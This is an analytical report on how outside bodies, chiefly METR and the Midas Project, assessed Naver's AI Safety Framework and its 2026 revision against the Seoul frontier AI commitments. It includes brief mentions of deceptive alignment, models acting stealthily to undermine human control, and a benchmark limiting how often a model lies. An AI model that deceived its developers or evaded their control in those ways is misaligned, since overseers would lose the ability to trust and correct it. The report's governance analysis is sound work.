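# How outsiders have assessed Naver's AI Safety Framework and its Seoul commitments

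## What Naver promised and what it published

Naver is a South Korean internet company that runs a search portal and an e-commerce platform. *AI for people*, a profile on the European Commission's Futurium website, calls it the country's leading platform company. Naver's main AI product is HyperCLOVA X, a family of large language models specialised in Korean, which it announced in August 2023.

In May 2024, Naver and fifteen other companies voluntarily promised to publish a policy on the severe risks of their most capable AI. Naver published its policy, the AI Safety Framework (ASF), on 17 June 2024. Several outside bodies have since examined it, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their findings concern the 2024 text. Naver published a substantially different version, ASF 2.0, on 7 July 2026 and now calls the earlier one "ASF Beta".

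### The Seoul commitments

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. AGORA's archive of AI policy documents has a copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Of the sixteen original signatories, two were South Korean (Naver and Samsung Electronics) and nine were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

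Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Such a framework is a policy on how the company will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Its most important promises are conditional. The company names a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and says in advance which safeguards it will add, or what it will stop doing, if a model reaches that threshold.

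The commitments group eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V belong to the first outcome, that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks. Paragraph VI belongs to the second, accountability, and paragraphs VII and VIII to the third, transparency towards outsiders. In short, each company will:

- I. assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
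- II. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, monitor how close its models are to them, explain how it chose them and give specific examples;
- III. explain how its mitigations will keep risks within those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could run without the developer's safeguards);
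- IV. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all;
- V. keep investing in its ability to do all of this;
- VI. adhere to paragraphs I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources;
- VII. publish how it is carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit;
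- VIII. explain how, if at all, governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its models' risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which they define as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Naver placed itself in that class when it called HyperCLOVA X a frontier AI model in an August 2024 blog post (NAVER, 2024). The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain why in public updates.

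### The 2024 framework

Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, told the Seoul summit on 21 May that the company would unveil its framework in June, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. Naver published the framework on its technology channel on 17 June. In a press release that day, it presented the framework as a more detailed successor to its 2021 AI ethics principles and its 2022 internal ethics consultation process, CHEC.

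The framework covers two categories of risk, loss of control and misuse. In the English edition, NAVER (2024) defines loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and says this goes far beyond the effects of today's automation. Misuse means using AI to develop hazardous biochemical weapons, or otherwise using a system in ways that go against its original purpose.

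In the Korean edition, NAVER (2024) distinguishes the two risks more precisely. It says that loss-of-control risk does not rise steadily as performance improves, although some people believe it could appear once systems are sufficiently advanced. It also says that misuse can happen however advanced the system is. This difference probably explains why Naver addresses loss of control with a timetable based on capability, and misuse with a grid that starts from a system's purpose.

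The timetable, which Naver calls the AI risk assessment scale, divides AI into three technological levels. "Hyperscale AI" has no evaluation cycle. Naver evaluates "frontier AI", the most capable systems that exist now or will exist in the next few years, every three months. It will set a cycle for "future AI" once it knows what such systems can do. If a frontier system's performance rises sixfold before the three months are up, Naver evaluates it then. The company says the amount of computing used in training can serve as the indicator of performance, since performance usually grows with a model's size.

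The increase in computing used for training determines when Naver checks a new model for signs of loss of control. Suppose Naver evaluates a model in January and finishes its successor in February. If the successor took six times as much computing to train, its evaluation is due in February, but if it took three times as much, the evaluation can wait until April. The framework does not list the tests Naver will run or specify the result that would make Naver hold a model back.

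For misuse, Naver uses its AI risk assessment matrix to assess every system on two criteria. The first is whether the system serves a general purpose or a special purpose in an area where its abilities could do unusual harm. The second is how much it needs safety guardrails, and teams from across the company judge this by estimating the probability of risks over the system's whole life cycle. The results determine which of four actions Naver takes.

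| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Low risk: deploy, then monitor | Risk identified: withhold until additional safety measures are in place |
| Special | Risk identified: open to authorised users only | High risk: do not deploy |

Naver's example of a special purpose is "biochemical weaponization" in the English edition, but developing biochemical materials in the Korean edition and the press release. The Korean wording fits the matrix better, because one cell allows access for authorised users, which makes sense for a research tool but hardly for a weapon.

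In the framework, Naver describes the "do not deploy" cell as a case that may arise in theory and attaches no conditions to the instruction. In the press release, however, it wrote that it withholds systems in need of extensive safety measures until it has sufficiently reduced their risks, "regardless of their intended use". Under that wording, Naver could eventually deploy a special-purpose system that had started in this cell.

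This example applies Naver's steps to an invented test result. A new version of HyperCLOVA X for a public chatbot would start in the upper row because its purpose is general. If testers then got it to produce usable instructions for making a toxic agent, the need for guardrails would be high, and Naver would withhold the model.

Naver's teams can now apply technical and policy measures. Technical measures include safety updates to the model, and policy measures would include rules on who may use the service and for what. The framework also requires that general-purpose systems not give users abilities that belong to a special use. The chatbot would have to stop helping with toxic agents, even if a licensed laboratory might legitimately want that help. Once Naver judges that the measures work and have reduced the risk sufficiently, it deploys the model and continues to monitor it. If they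 do not work, Naver withholds the model, with no time limit. If Naver had built the same model for biochemical work, with the same need for guardrails, it would have been in the lower row, under "do not deploy".

Decisions pass through three bodies. The Future AI Center brings different teams together to discuss risks at the working level. A risk management working group then determines which issues go to the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Naver set up the center in January 2024 directly under its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, with about 100 members, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*.

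Naver says it involves outsiders through research partnerships with Seoul National University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), user feedback, and a public red-teaming challenge in April 2024. Participants in the challenge tried to get language models to produce harmful output in seven areas, including cyberattacks and discrimination.

### ASF 2.0

The 2024 framework deals with AI systems and sorts them by how advanced they are and what they are for. The July 2026 version, ASF 2.0, instead deals with AI services, the products people use, which may combine several models (NAVER, 2026).

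Its risk taxonomy combines three values with three groups that Naver undertakes to protect, giving nine classes of risk, such as economic harm to users or discrimination against members of society. The groups are users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". The values are life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. From this starting point, Naver identifies more specific risks for each service. Naver says it built the nine classes on the misuse risks in the 2024 framework.

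Naver then uses an impact assessment matrix to decide how much precaution a service needs. It checks whether the service falls in a special domain, which now means an area of "high-impact AI" under South Korea's AI Basic Act. A special-domain service with a high impact on the protected groups and values counts as high risk, so Naver carries out an impact assessment before launch and continues to evaluate its safety afterwards. Naver sets up suitable safety measures in advance for special-domain services with a low impact and for general services with a broad scope and a high expected impact. General services with a narrow scope and a low impact also get safety measures, and Naver responds to problems and makes improvements after launch.

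Naver applies the matrix to individual products through CHEC 2.0, a company-wide review process that covers a service from planning to evaluation after launch. The 2022 version of CHEC dealt with ethics, and the new version adds safety. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Naver has already used CHEC 2.0 on AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June 2026.

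Service teams work through the review with the AI Safety Center, a dedicated unit that Naver founded in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer. Together they form part of a three-layer system of oversight:

- the teams that plan and run services and develop models put ASF 2.0 into practice;
- the corporate responsibility officer's organisation, with the risk management working group and the AI Safety Center, manages and supports their work;
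- the board of directors, through its risk management committee, oversees the system and makes the final decisions.

The working group and the board thus keep their places from 2024, while the Future AI Center no longer appears.

ASF 2.0 also drops the loss-of-control category, the three-month cycle, the sixfold trigger, the biochemical example and the rule that opens some systems to authorised users only. No cell of its matrix now forbids deployment. Even in the highest-risk cell, the response is assessment and continuing evaluation. Naver says it will use its safety evaluations to determine whether a service meets its safety standards, but it does not say what happens to a service that fails. The word "frontier" appears once, in the preface, where Naver describes the purpose of the 2024 framework.

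Naver gives three reasons for the change. First, it is building AI into its existing services, a strategy it calls "On-Service AI", and the same model can pose different risks in different services. Second, generative AI products used to rely on a single large model, but many now combine internal and external models of various sizes, so a review must also examine the combination. Third, the AI Basic Act came into effect on 22 January 2026. When Naver presented ASF 2.0 in Seoul on 8 July, its AI safety policy leader, Song Dae-seop, similarly said, according to Lee, that the problem had grown from making one model safe to running services that combine several models for tens of millions of people. None of these reasons directly addresses loss of control. Naver comes closest in the closing pages, where it notes that AI agents increasingly reason and act on their own within limits that users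 set, and promises to examine risks that need a new definition.

The company followed up in September 2026 with an "AI Safety Progress Report" on how it applies ASF 2.0 in actual services, according to 정's *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (2026). A second Korean news report, 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026), says the work involved 110 separate risks and 10,000 checks.

### Which copy of the 2024 framework is online

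The current copy of the 2024 framework lists 17 June 2024 on its cover as the initial publication date and the NAVER AI Safety Center as manager. That centre did not exist until March 2026, so Naver must have reissued the file at least 21 months after first publication.

NAVER (2024) is an earlier English version of the framework, posted on the company's HyperCLOVA X blog and dated 7 August 2024. It does not name a manager. Its wording matches the reissued file from the opening to the passage on external collaborations, apart from small differences in layout and order. Both versions have the same two risk categories, three-month and sixfold rule, four matrix cells, and chain from the Future AI Center to the board.

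The blog version ends after the external collaborations, while the reissued file continues with a section called "Looking Ahead". In it, Naver says it plans to develop "sovereign AI" (models that reflect a particular country's language and culture) with partners abroad, build the framework into CHEC, make its safety governance more concrete, and work with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This section may well have been in the original text. The press release of 17 June 2024 already describes the plans for sovereign AI, and a Korean page heading left in the English file suggests that Naver translated the section from Korean. Either way, the section adds plans without changing the 2024 rules.

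## Did Naver keep its Seoul commitments?

Naver published a framework well before the deadline, but the 2024 text contains only part of what the company had promised. Outside trackers can therefore reach different conclusions about Naver, depending on whether they count published documents or grade their contents.

### Was it on time?

Naver signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 and published its framework on 17 June. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, so the framework was almost eight months early. The English blog version came out on 7 August 2024, six months before the deadline.

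METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of companies' published documents, includes Naver's and those of eleven other companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, also counts Naver among the companies that published a framework.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by late 2025, the original sixteen and four that joined later. Twelve had published frontier AI safety policies. Of the other eight, six had no safety framework at all by METR's count: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

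METR describes the other two companies, IBM and Samsung, separately. It says IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other device. METR (2025) had been more generous in March 2025, when it called the two companies' papers "similar documents" published in response to the commitments. If both counted, the total would be fourteen out of twenty.

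METR's treatment of IBM suggests that a company needs more than a general statement on AI governance to get into the main list. Naver's place there means that it published a policy on severe risks, but METR says explicitly that indexing a document is not an endorsement of its substance.

### How the Midas Project graded the signatories

The Midas Project assessed the content of companies' frameworks as well as whether they had published them. In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, it gave the sixteen original signatories letter grades and checked whether each had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not done so when it announced the results on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

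In its announcement, the Midas Project did not give Naver's grade or say whether Naver was one of the ten, but it found that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete across all the companies, including Naver. It also credited many of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing biological weapons, cybersecurity, models that act autonomously, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Naver's 2024 framework names biochemical weapons and loss of control, but it mentions cyberattacks only as one topic of a public red-teaming challenge.

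### The text against the commitments

The table compares both versions of Naver's framework with the eight paragraphs of the commitments, as archived by AGORA. The verdicts are interpretations of the documents and do not come from METR or the Midas Project. "Partly" means Naver addresses the paragraph but leaves out an important part of it.

| Paragraph | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Partly | Partly |
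| II. Thresholds for intolerable risk | No | No |
| III. Mitigations | Partly | Partly |
| IV. Response when a model reaches a threshold | Partly | No |
| V. Continued investment | Yes, on paper | Yes, on paper |
| VI. Governance | Yes, on paper | Yes, on paper |
| VII. Public transparency | Partly | Partly |
| VIII. Outside involvement | Partly | Partly |

**Risk assessment.** In the 2024 framework, Naver says it assesses risks at every stage from development to deployment. Its misuse matrix also considers a system's purpose, as paragraph I requires. The framework is weaker on loss of control. Under paragraph I, companies should assess a model before deploying it, but Naver schedules these evaluations every three months, regardless of when it deploys a model. Unless a new model reached the sixfold trigger, Naver could release it before evaluating it for loss of control. Companies should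 also consider, where appropriate, the results of evaluations by independent testers and their home governments. Naver does not provide for either.

The most serious gap is in thresholds. Naver names no result that would make the risk intolerable, and the sixfold trigger only brings an evaluation forward.

For misuse, Naver does have a dividing line, between a low and a high need for guardrails, and it affects whether Naver releases a system. This line could in principle qualify as a threshold, because the commitments let companies base thresholds on estimates of risk or on the deployment setting. However, the commitments also say that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and Naver does not state how likely or how severe a harm must be before the need for guardrails is high. Two teams could see the same test results for a chatbot and rate its need for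 guardrails differently, and an outsider could not tell which team was right.

A usable threshold might be that Naver will not release a model if testers with no chemistry training can use it to work out how to make a known nerve agent. Under Paragraph II, companies should give specific examples of this kind, explain how they chose their thresholds, and get input from trusted actors such as the home government where appropriate. Naver's only example is the phrase "biochemical weaponization", and it does not explain how it chose its thresholds or indicate that it had any outside input.

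**Mitigations.** Naver's limits on access and on special-use abilities could reduce severe risks, but the tools it names are less suited to the task. Naver applies three research datasets to HyperCLOVA X, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, which reflect Korean culture and society. In its press release of 17 June 2024, Naver described a Korean dataset from its research as a way to reduce bias on sensitive social issues such as religion and ethics. Reducing such bias is valuable in a chatbot for the Korean public, but it does not show whether the chatbot can help someone make a weapon.

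Paragraph III also mentions security controls for unreleased model weights, and the 2024 framework has none. Naver does have a general security programme. Its current website lists a bug bounty (payments to people who report security flaws) and international information security certifications, but does not mention model weights there either.

**Response when a model reaches a threshold.** The 2024 framework commits Naver to holding systems back from release when the need for guardrails is high. But paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments covers development as well as deployment, and Naver never says it would stop developing a model. This matters most for loss of control, because a model could cause harm inside the company or be stolen before release. Naver also doesn't say what it would do if a quarterly evaluation found signs of danger.

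**Investment and governance.** Naver promises to monitor systems after deployment and keep updating the framework, and it publishes parts of its safety research. It assigns roles at three levels, up to the board. These provisions are brief, but they cover most of what companies are expected to set out under paragraphs V and VI. Paragraph VI also requires companies to follow the first five paragraphs in practice, and a policy document cannot prove that they do.

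**Transparency and outside involvement.** Naver published its rules but did not commit to publishing the results of applying them. It also did not say whether it would give the South Korean government details that it could not make public, which paragraph VII calls for where appropriate. It describes how universities, users and red-teaming participants help it find problems. Under paragraph VIII, companies should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge whether the framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. Naver's framework does not cover this, although the wording would have allowed Naver to answer that outsiders have no such role.

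Besides the eight paragraphs, the signatories affirmed a list of current best practices, including red-teaming for "severe and novel threats", safeguards against insiders who might steal model weights, ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and video, and public reporting of what models can and cannot do. Naver's April 2024 challenge was red-teaming, but most of its seven areas, such as bias, disinformation and inconsistency, were everyday problems. Cyberattacks came closest to a severe threat.

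### Does ASF 2.0 still meet the commitments?

NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (ASF 2.0, 2026) meets the Seoul commitments better than the 2024 text on openness but worse on severe risk. It promises regular progress reports, advice from independent experts on safety evaluations and key decisions, and notices where users might mistake AI output for real content. These additions bring Naver closer to meeting paragraphs VII and VIII and the list of best practices. But ASF 2.0 sets no threshold for intolerable risk and no longer provides for withholding a system, so it fails paragraphs II and IV. The commitments require companies to explain such changes publicly, and Naver gave no reasons for dropping loss of control or the rule against deployment. Naver could argue that the commitments don't apply to its current models because it no longer builds frontier AI, but ASF 2.0 does not make that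 argument.

### Did the quarterly evaluations take place?

The three-month evaluation cycle was the easiest promise to check in the 2024 framework. Naver called quarterly evaluation "our goal" in the framework, but stated without qualification in a press release the same day that it assesses the risks of frontier systems every three months. If the cycle began when the framework was published, eight evaluations were due before ASF 2.0 appeared in July 2026.

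There appears to be no public evidence that any of the evaluations took place. Naver's AI safety page presents its ethics principles and ASF 2.0, but no evaluation results. In its *Integrated Report 2024*, Naver says it has disclosed its "AI safety governance framework and research outcomes", which is not a claim to have carried out the evaluations. The September 2026 progress report concerns ASF 2.0, which has no quarterly cycle.

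Naver may still have done the evaluations. It never promised to publish the results, and paragraph VII makes an exception for sensitive commercial information. But that exception seems unlikely to cover everything. Naver could have published the date of each evaluation, the models involved and whether it found signs of danger without revealing much to competitors.

It is also unclear whether Naver thought the evaluation cycle applied to its own models. In one sentence of its August 2024 blog post, Naver called HyperCLOVA X both a frontier AI model and one of the world's first three "hyper-scale" generative models. These are separate levels on Naver's risk assessment scale, and only frontier AI has an evaluation cycle. The framework does not assign HyperCLOVA X to either level. The cycle required eight evaluations if the model was frontier AI, but none if it was only hyperscale AI. In the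 second case, Naver's main safeguard against loss of control did not apply to its main model.

### Should Naver get credit for trying?

Naver has a reasonable case for leniency. The commitments were voluntary, and Naver acted on them within a month, while several larger or better-known signatories took much longer or published nothing. It also had little to copy in South Korea, where its framework was the first attempt of its kind, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*. The commitments also leave much open, repeatedly using "as appropriate" without defining how much risk is too much.

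Other AI companies have loosened their rules too. On 7 July 2026, the day Naver published ASF 2.0, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the latest AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies. The index's reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

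These points excuse some of the gaps but not the main one. The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, but it must set some. When the UK government announced the commitments, it said the frameworks would outline when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and what companies would do to keep within their thresholds. Companies also gain public credit for voluntary promises, and the Midas Project argued that governments and civil society should make sure they do not benefit from that credit while failing to follow through.

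The trend among other companies is a weak defence too. The reviewers of the AI Safety Index described it as "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Unlike those companies, Naver never specified a danger threshold in its 2024 framework that it could later weaken.

Early publication is the best argument in Naver's favour, since a company that publishes first is likely to leave things out. But it also gave Naver almost eight months before the deadline to define what it meant by a high need for guardrails, and Naver had another seventeen months before it replaced the framework. In the new version, Naver removed the category instead of defining it.

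## Which common safety elements METR found in Naver's framework

METR has examined Naver's 2024 framework twice, in the March and December 2025 editions of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Both times it found five of the nine elements it looks for. The four missing elements include capability thresholds, which most of the other elements depend on, and model weight security, which all eleven other companies' frameworks include.

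### How METR compares the policies

METR drew up its list of elements in August 2024 from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It then looked for the same elements in nine other companies' policies, including Naver's. For each element, METR lists the companies whose policies include it and quotes the relevant passages. It does not grade the passages, and it calls its report descriptive rather than a set of recommendations.

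The table gives the results of the December 2025 edition.

| Element | What METR looks for | Companies (of 12) | Naver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for new mitigations | 9 | No |
| Model weight security | Measures that keep unauthorised people from getting the weights | 11 | No |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access or on the model itself that prevent misuse of dangerous abilities | 12 | Yes |
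| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment to stop deployment if dangerous abilities appear before adequate mitigations | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | The same commitment for further development | 8 | No |
| Capability elicitation | Tests that bring out a model's full abilities, so that the company does not underestimate them | 7 | No |
| Evaluation frequency | Concrete timelines for when and how often to evaluate | 9 | Yes |
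| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of how the company carries out its policy | 12 | Yes |
| Update policy | An intention to revise the policy periodically, with a procedure for doing so | 12 | Yes |

### The five elements Naver has

**Evaluation frequency.** Naver's commitment on evaluation frequency is its most specific. METR quotes the passage on quarterly evaluations for loss of control and the sixfold trigger. Three months is the shortest fixed interval in the company passages METR quotes on timing. Microsoft checks its models at least every six months, and Anthropic reassesses a model after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

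But Naver's trigger for an early evaluation is looser. Anthropic's is a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms. OpenAI's earlier policy, which METR quoted in March, promised new evaluations after a twofold increase. Naver's schedule is also only a "goal".

**Accountability.** METR quotes a passage in which Naver lists the three bodies that handle risks and commits to having its board make the final decision. All three bodies are internal, although METR's definition of accountability also covers outside scrutiny and disclosure. Anthropic, in its passage, promises a third-party compliance review about once a year, a way for staff to report violations anonymously, and public summaries of its evaluations. METR notes that some companies may cover parts of accountability in separate policies.

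**Update policy.** METR relies on half a sentence from Naver's introduction, which says the framework will be "continuously updated to keep up with changing environments". Naver sets no date for a review and doesn't specify who must approve changes. It took more than two years to publish a new version. OpenAI promises to review its policy at least once a year, and Anthropic requires board approval and keeps a log of changes. Cohere's and xAI's passages are about as loose as Naver's, which helps explain why METR found this element in all twelve companies' policies.

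**Deployment mitigations.** In the passage METR quotes, Naver says it must put "appropriate guardrails" around systems once it has identified their risks and keep monitoring them after deployment, but it doesn't name any guardrails. METR could have chosen better evidence from NAVER's *AI Safety Framework* (2024), which restricts some systems to authorised users and keeps special-use abilities out of general-purpose systems. Those rules are much closer to METR's definition, so the quotation makes the framework look weaker on this element than it is.

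**Conditions for halting deployment.** METR uses the same passage for this element. The key sentence begins, "We should only deploy AI systems if those safeguards have proven effective". "Should" is weaker than Amazon's commitment that it "will not deploy" a model until it has found adequate safeguards. Naver is firmer in its matrix, where one cell reads "Do not deploy AI systems". Unlike Anthropic's policy, neither Naver passage mentions withdrawing a system that is already in use.

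The larger problem is that Naver does not say what would prove a safeguard effective. Suppose a chatbot still answers one in fifty dangerous questions about biology and chemistry after its developer has added a filter. xAI's criterion would allow deployment, because xAI accepts an answer rate of less than one in twenty on its own benchmark of such questions. Outsiders can check that criterion, even if they think it too lenient. Naver's framework would be consistent with either deploying the chatbot or holding it back. METR counts the two companies alike because both have a condition for halting deployment.

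### The four elements Naver lacks

In most of the policies METR describes, a capability threshold determines when the other safeguards apply. Amazon's threshold for weapons, for instance, is a model that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Naver's framework has no comparable threshold, so it doesn't define when its promises to add guardrails and delay deployment would apply.

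METR found no thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. This puts Naver's text far from the norm in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Naver says it will work with closely. The Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* calls thresholds "an essential element" and says that all safety frameworks set them in advance, which is not quite true by METR's count.

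**Model weight security.** Naver is the only one of the twelve companies without this element. METR points out that deployment mitigations work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Someone who stole Naver's weights could ignore its rule about authorised users, for instance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, thieves would also not face the legal and commercial pressures that push developers towards safe deployment. The review found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

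Naver may well protect its weights without saying so in its framework. Another company's written commitment is also weak evidence that it protects its own. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies' record of keeping earlier voluntary commitments was worst on weight security.

**Conditions for halting development.** METR says that holding back a release may not be enough, both because of the risk of theft and because some problems, such as deceptive alignment, can be detected and corrected only during training. METR credits NVIDIA with this element because its policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", so Naver would not have needed to add much to get credit too.

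**Capability elicitation.** A model trained to refuse harmful requests can look harmless in a test until someone finds a prompt that gets round the refusals. To avoid underestimating a model, testers can fine-tune it not to refuse, improve their prompts, or give it tools such as web search. Naver's misuse matrix depends on this testing being done well. If weak testing led a team to rate a chatbot's need for guardrails as low, Naver would deploy it as low risk.

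Like Naver, G42 builds models for particular languages. It commits to elicitation, the effort to find a model's full abilities, and adds that it may test models made for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. Naver says it evaluates its models with local datasets, which covers the language but not elicitation.

METR's December edition also includes passages from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 alongside the companies' policies. The Code covers all four elements Naver lacks, and the California law covers thresholds and weight security. METR cautions that a company with a gap in its policy is not necessarily breaking these rules, since the rules may not apply to it.

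### Naver beside the other eleven companies

METR does not rank the companies, but its lists make it possible to count each one's elements.

| Company | March 2025 | December 2025 | Missing in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | 9 each | 9 each | None |
| Meta | 8 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | 7 | Halting deployment, elicitation |
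| xAI | 5 | 6 | Halting development, elicitation, evaluation frequency |
| Naver | 5 | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation |
| NVIDIA | 3 | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, elicitation, evaluation frequency |
| Cohere | 3 | 4 | Thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, elicitation, evaluation frequency |

With five elements, Naver ties with NVIDIA for tenth place, ahead of Cohere. Every company has three of the five (deployment mitigations, accountability and an update policy). Not every company has the other two, an evaluation schedule and a condition for halting deployment.

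In March, Naver had the same five elements and tied with xAI for ninth place. It slipped because other companies gained elements, and some of those gains probably came from how METR read the policies rather than from new policies. Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere all gained elements between the two editions, although METR's index marks only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as updated. METR also acknowledges that it may have overlooked relevant elements. A difference of one element between two companies therefore means little, but Naver is too far behind the top group for METR's reading to explain the gap.

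The list also favours some companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine elements partly because METR derived them from their policies. The list does not include Naver's main idea on misuse, which is that a system's purpose should help determine who may use it.

### How METR describes Naver's threat models

METR also lists each policy's threat models, the ways a company thinks its AI could cause severe harm. Naver's entry reads "Loss of Control, Misuse (e.g., biochemical weaponization)". Most of the other entries are narrower. G42's covers biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and Amazon's covers weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research.

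xAI's entry uses almost the same two headings as Naver's. But xAI goes on to attach tests to them, including a limit on how often a model may lie on a benchmark called MASK. Naver's categories stay general. Its definition of misuse takes in any use against a system's original purpose, which could mean a nerve agent or a school essay.

METR devotes one section to each of the three most common threat models (biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research) and another to less common ones such as loss of control. It quotes companies' descriptions of specific dangerous abilities in each, but Naver appears in none of these sections. The omission is significant for loss of control because Naver describes the outcome it fears but no ability that would warn of it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, watches for models that understand their situation and can act stealthily enough to undermine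 human control.

### Has METR assessed ASF 2.0?

METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November 2026, shows no edition newer than the one of 9 December 2025. That edition's finding of five elements therefore applies only to the 2024 framework. The June 2026 copy of METR's index, *Published company policies*, also predates ASF 2.0, so it does not show whether METR has since added the new framework.

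If METR applied the same list to ASF 2.0, Naver would probably lose its credit for halting deployment, because the new version no longer provides for withholding a system. Naver might also lose its credit for evaluation frequency, because it has replaced the quarterly cycle with evaluations of high-risk services before and after launch.

### Other comparisons

Other researchers have written little about how detailed Naver's framework is, and some early work left it out. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, an academic paper from September 2024, counted only four companies with published frameworks and described another thirteen Seoul signatories as committed to producing theirs. Naver must be among those thirteen, although the English text of its framework had already been online for a month. The paper may have missed Naver's framework or excluded it under its own definition of a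 safety framework.

Korean coverage of the 2024 text appears to consist mainly of news reports about Naver's announcement, with no detailed independent analysis.

The most useful comparison for Naver's approach is *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), although it does not cover Naver. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues chose these five as among the most established and say the choice is not a judgement of quality.

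Naver's framework follows some of Ziosi and colleagues' recommendations, but not all. They advise developers to fit risk assessment to a model's expected applications, which Naver's matrix does by starting from a system's purpose. They want thresholds to reflect both the likelihood and the severity of risks, and Naver says it estimates their probability. They also ask companies to justify their criteria and to state in advance which decision each result will lead to. Naver's matrix lists the decisions but not the results that would lead to them.
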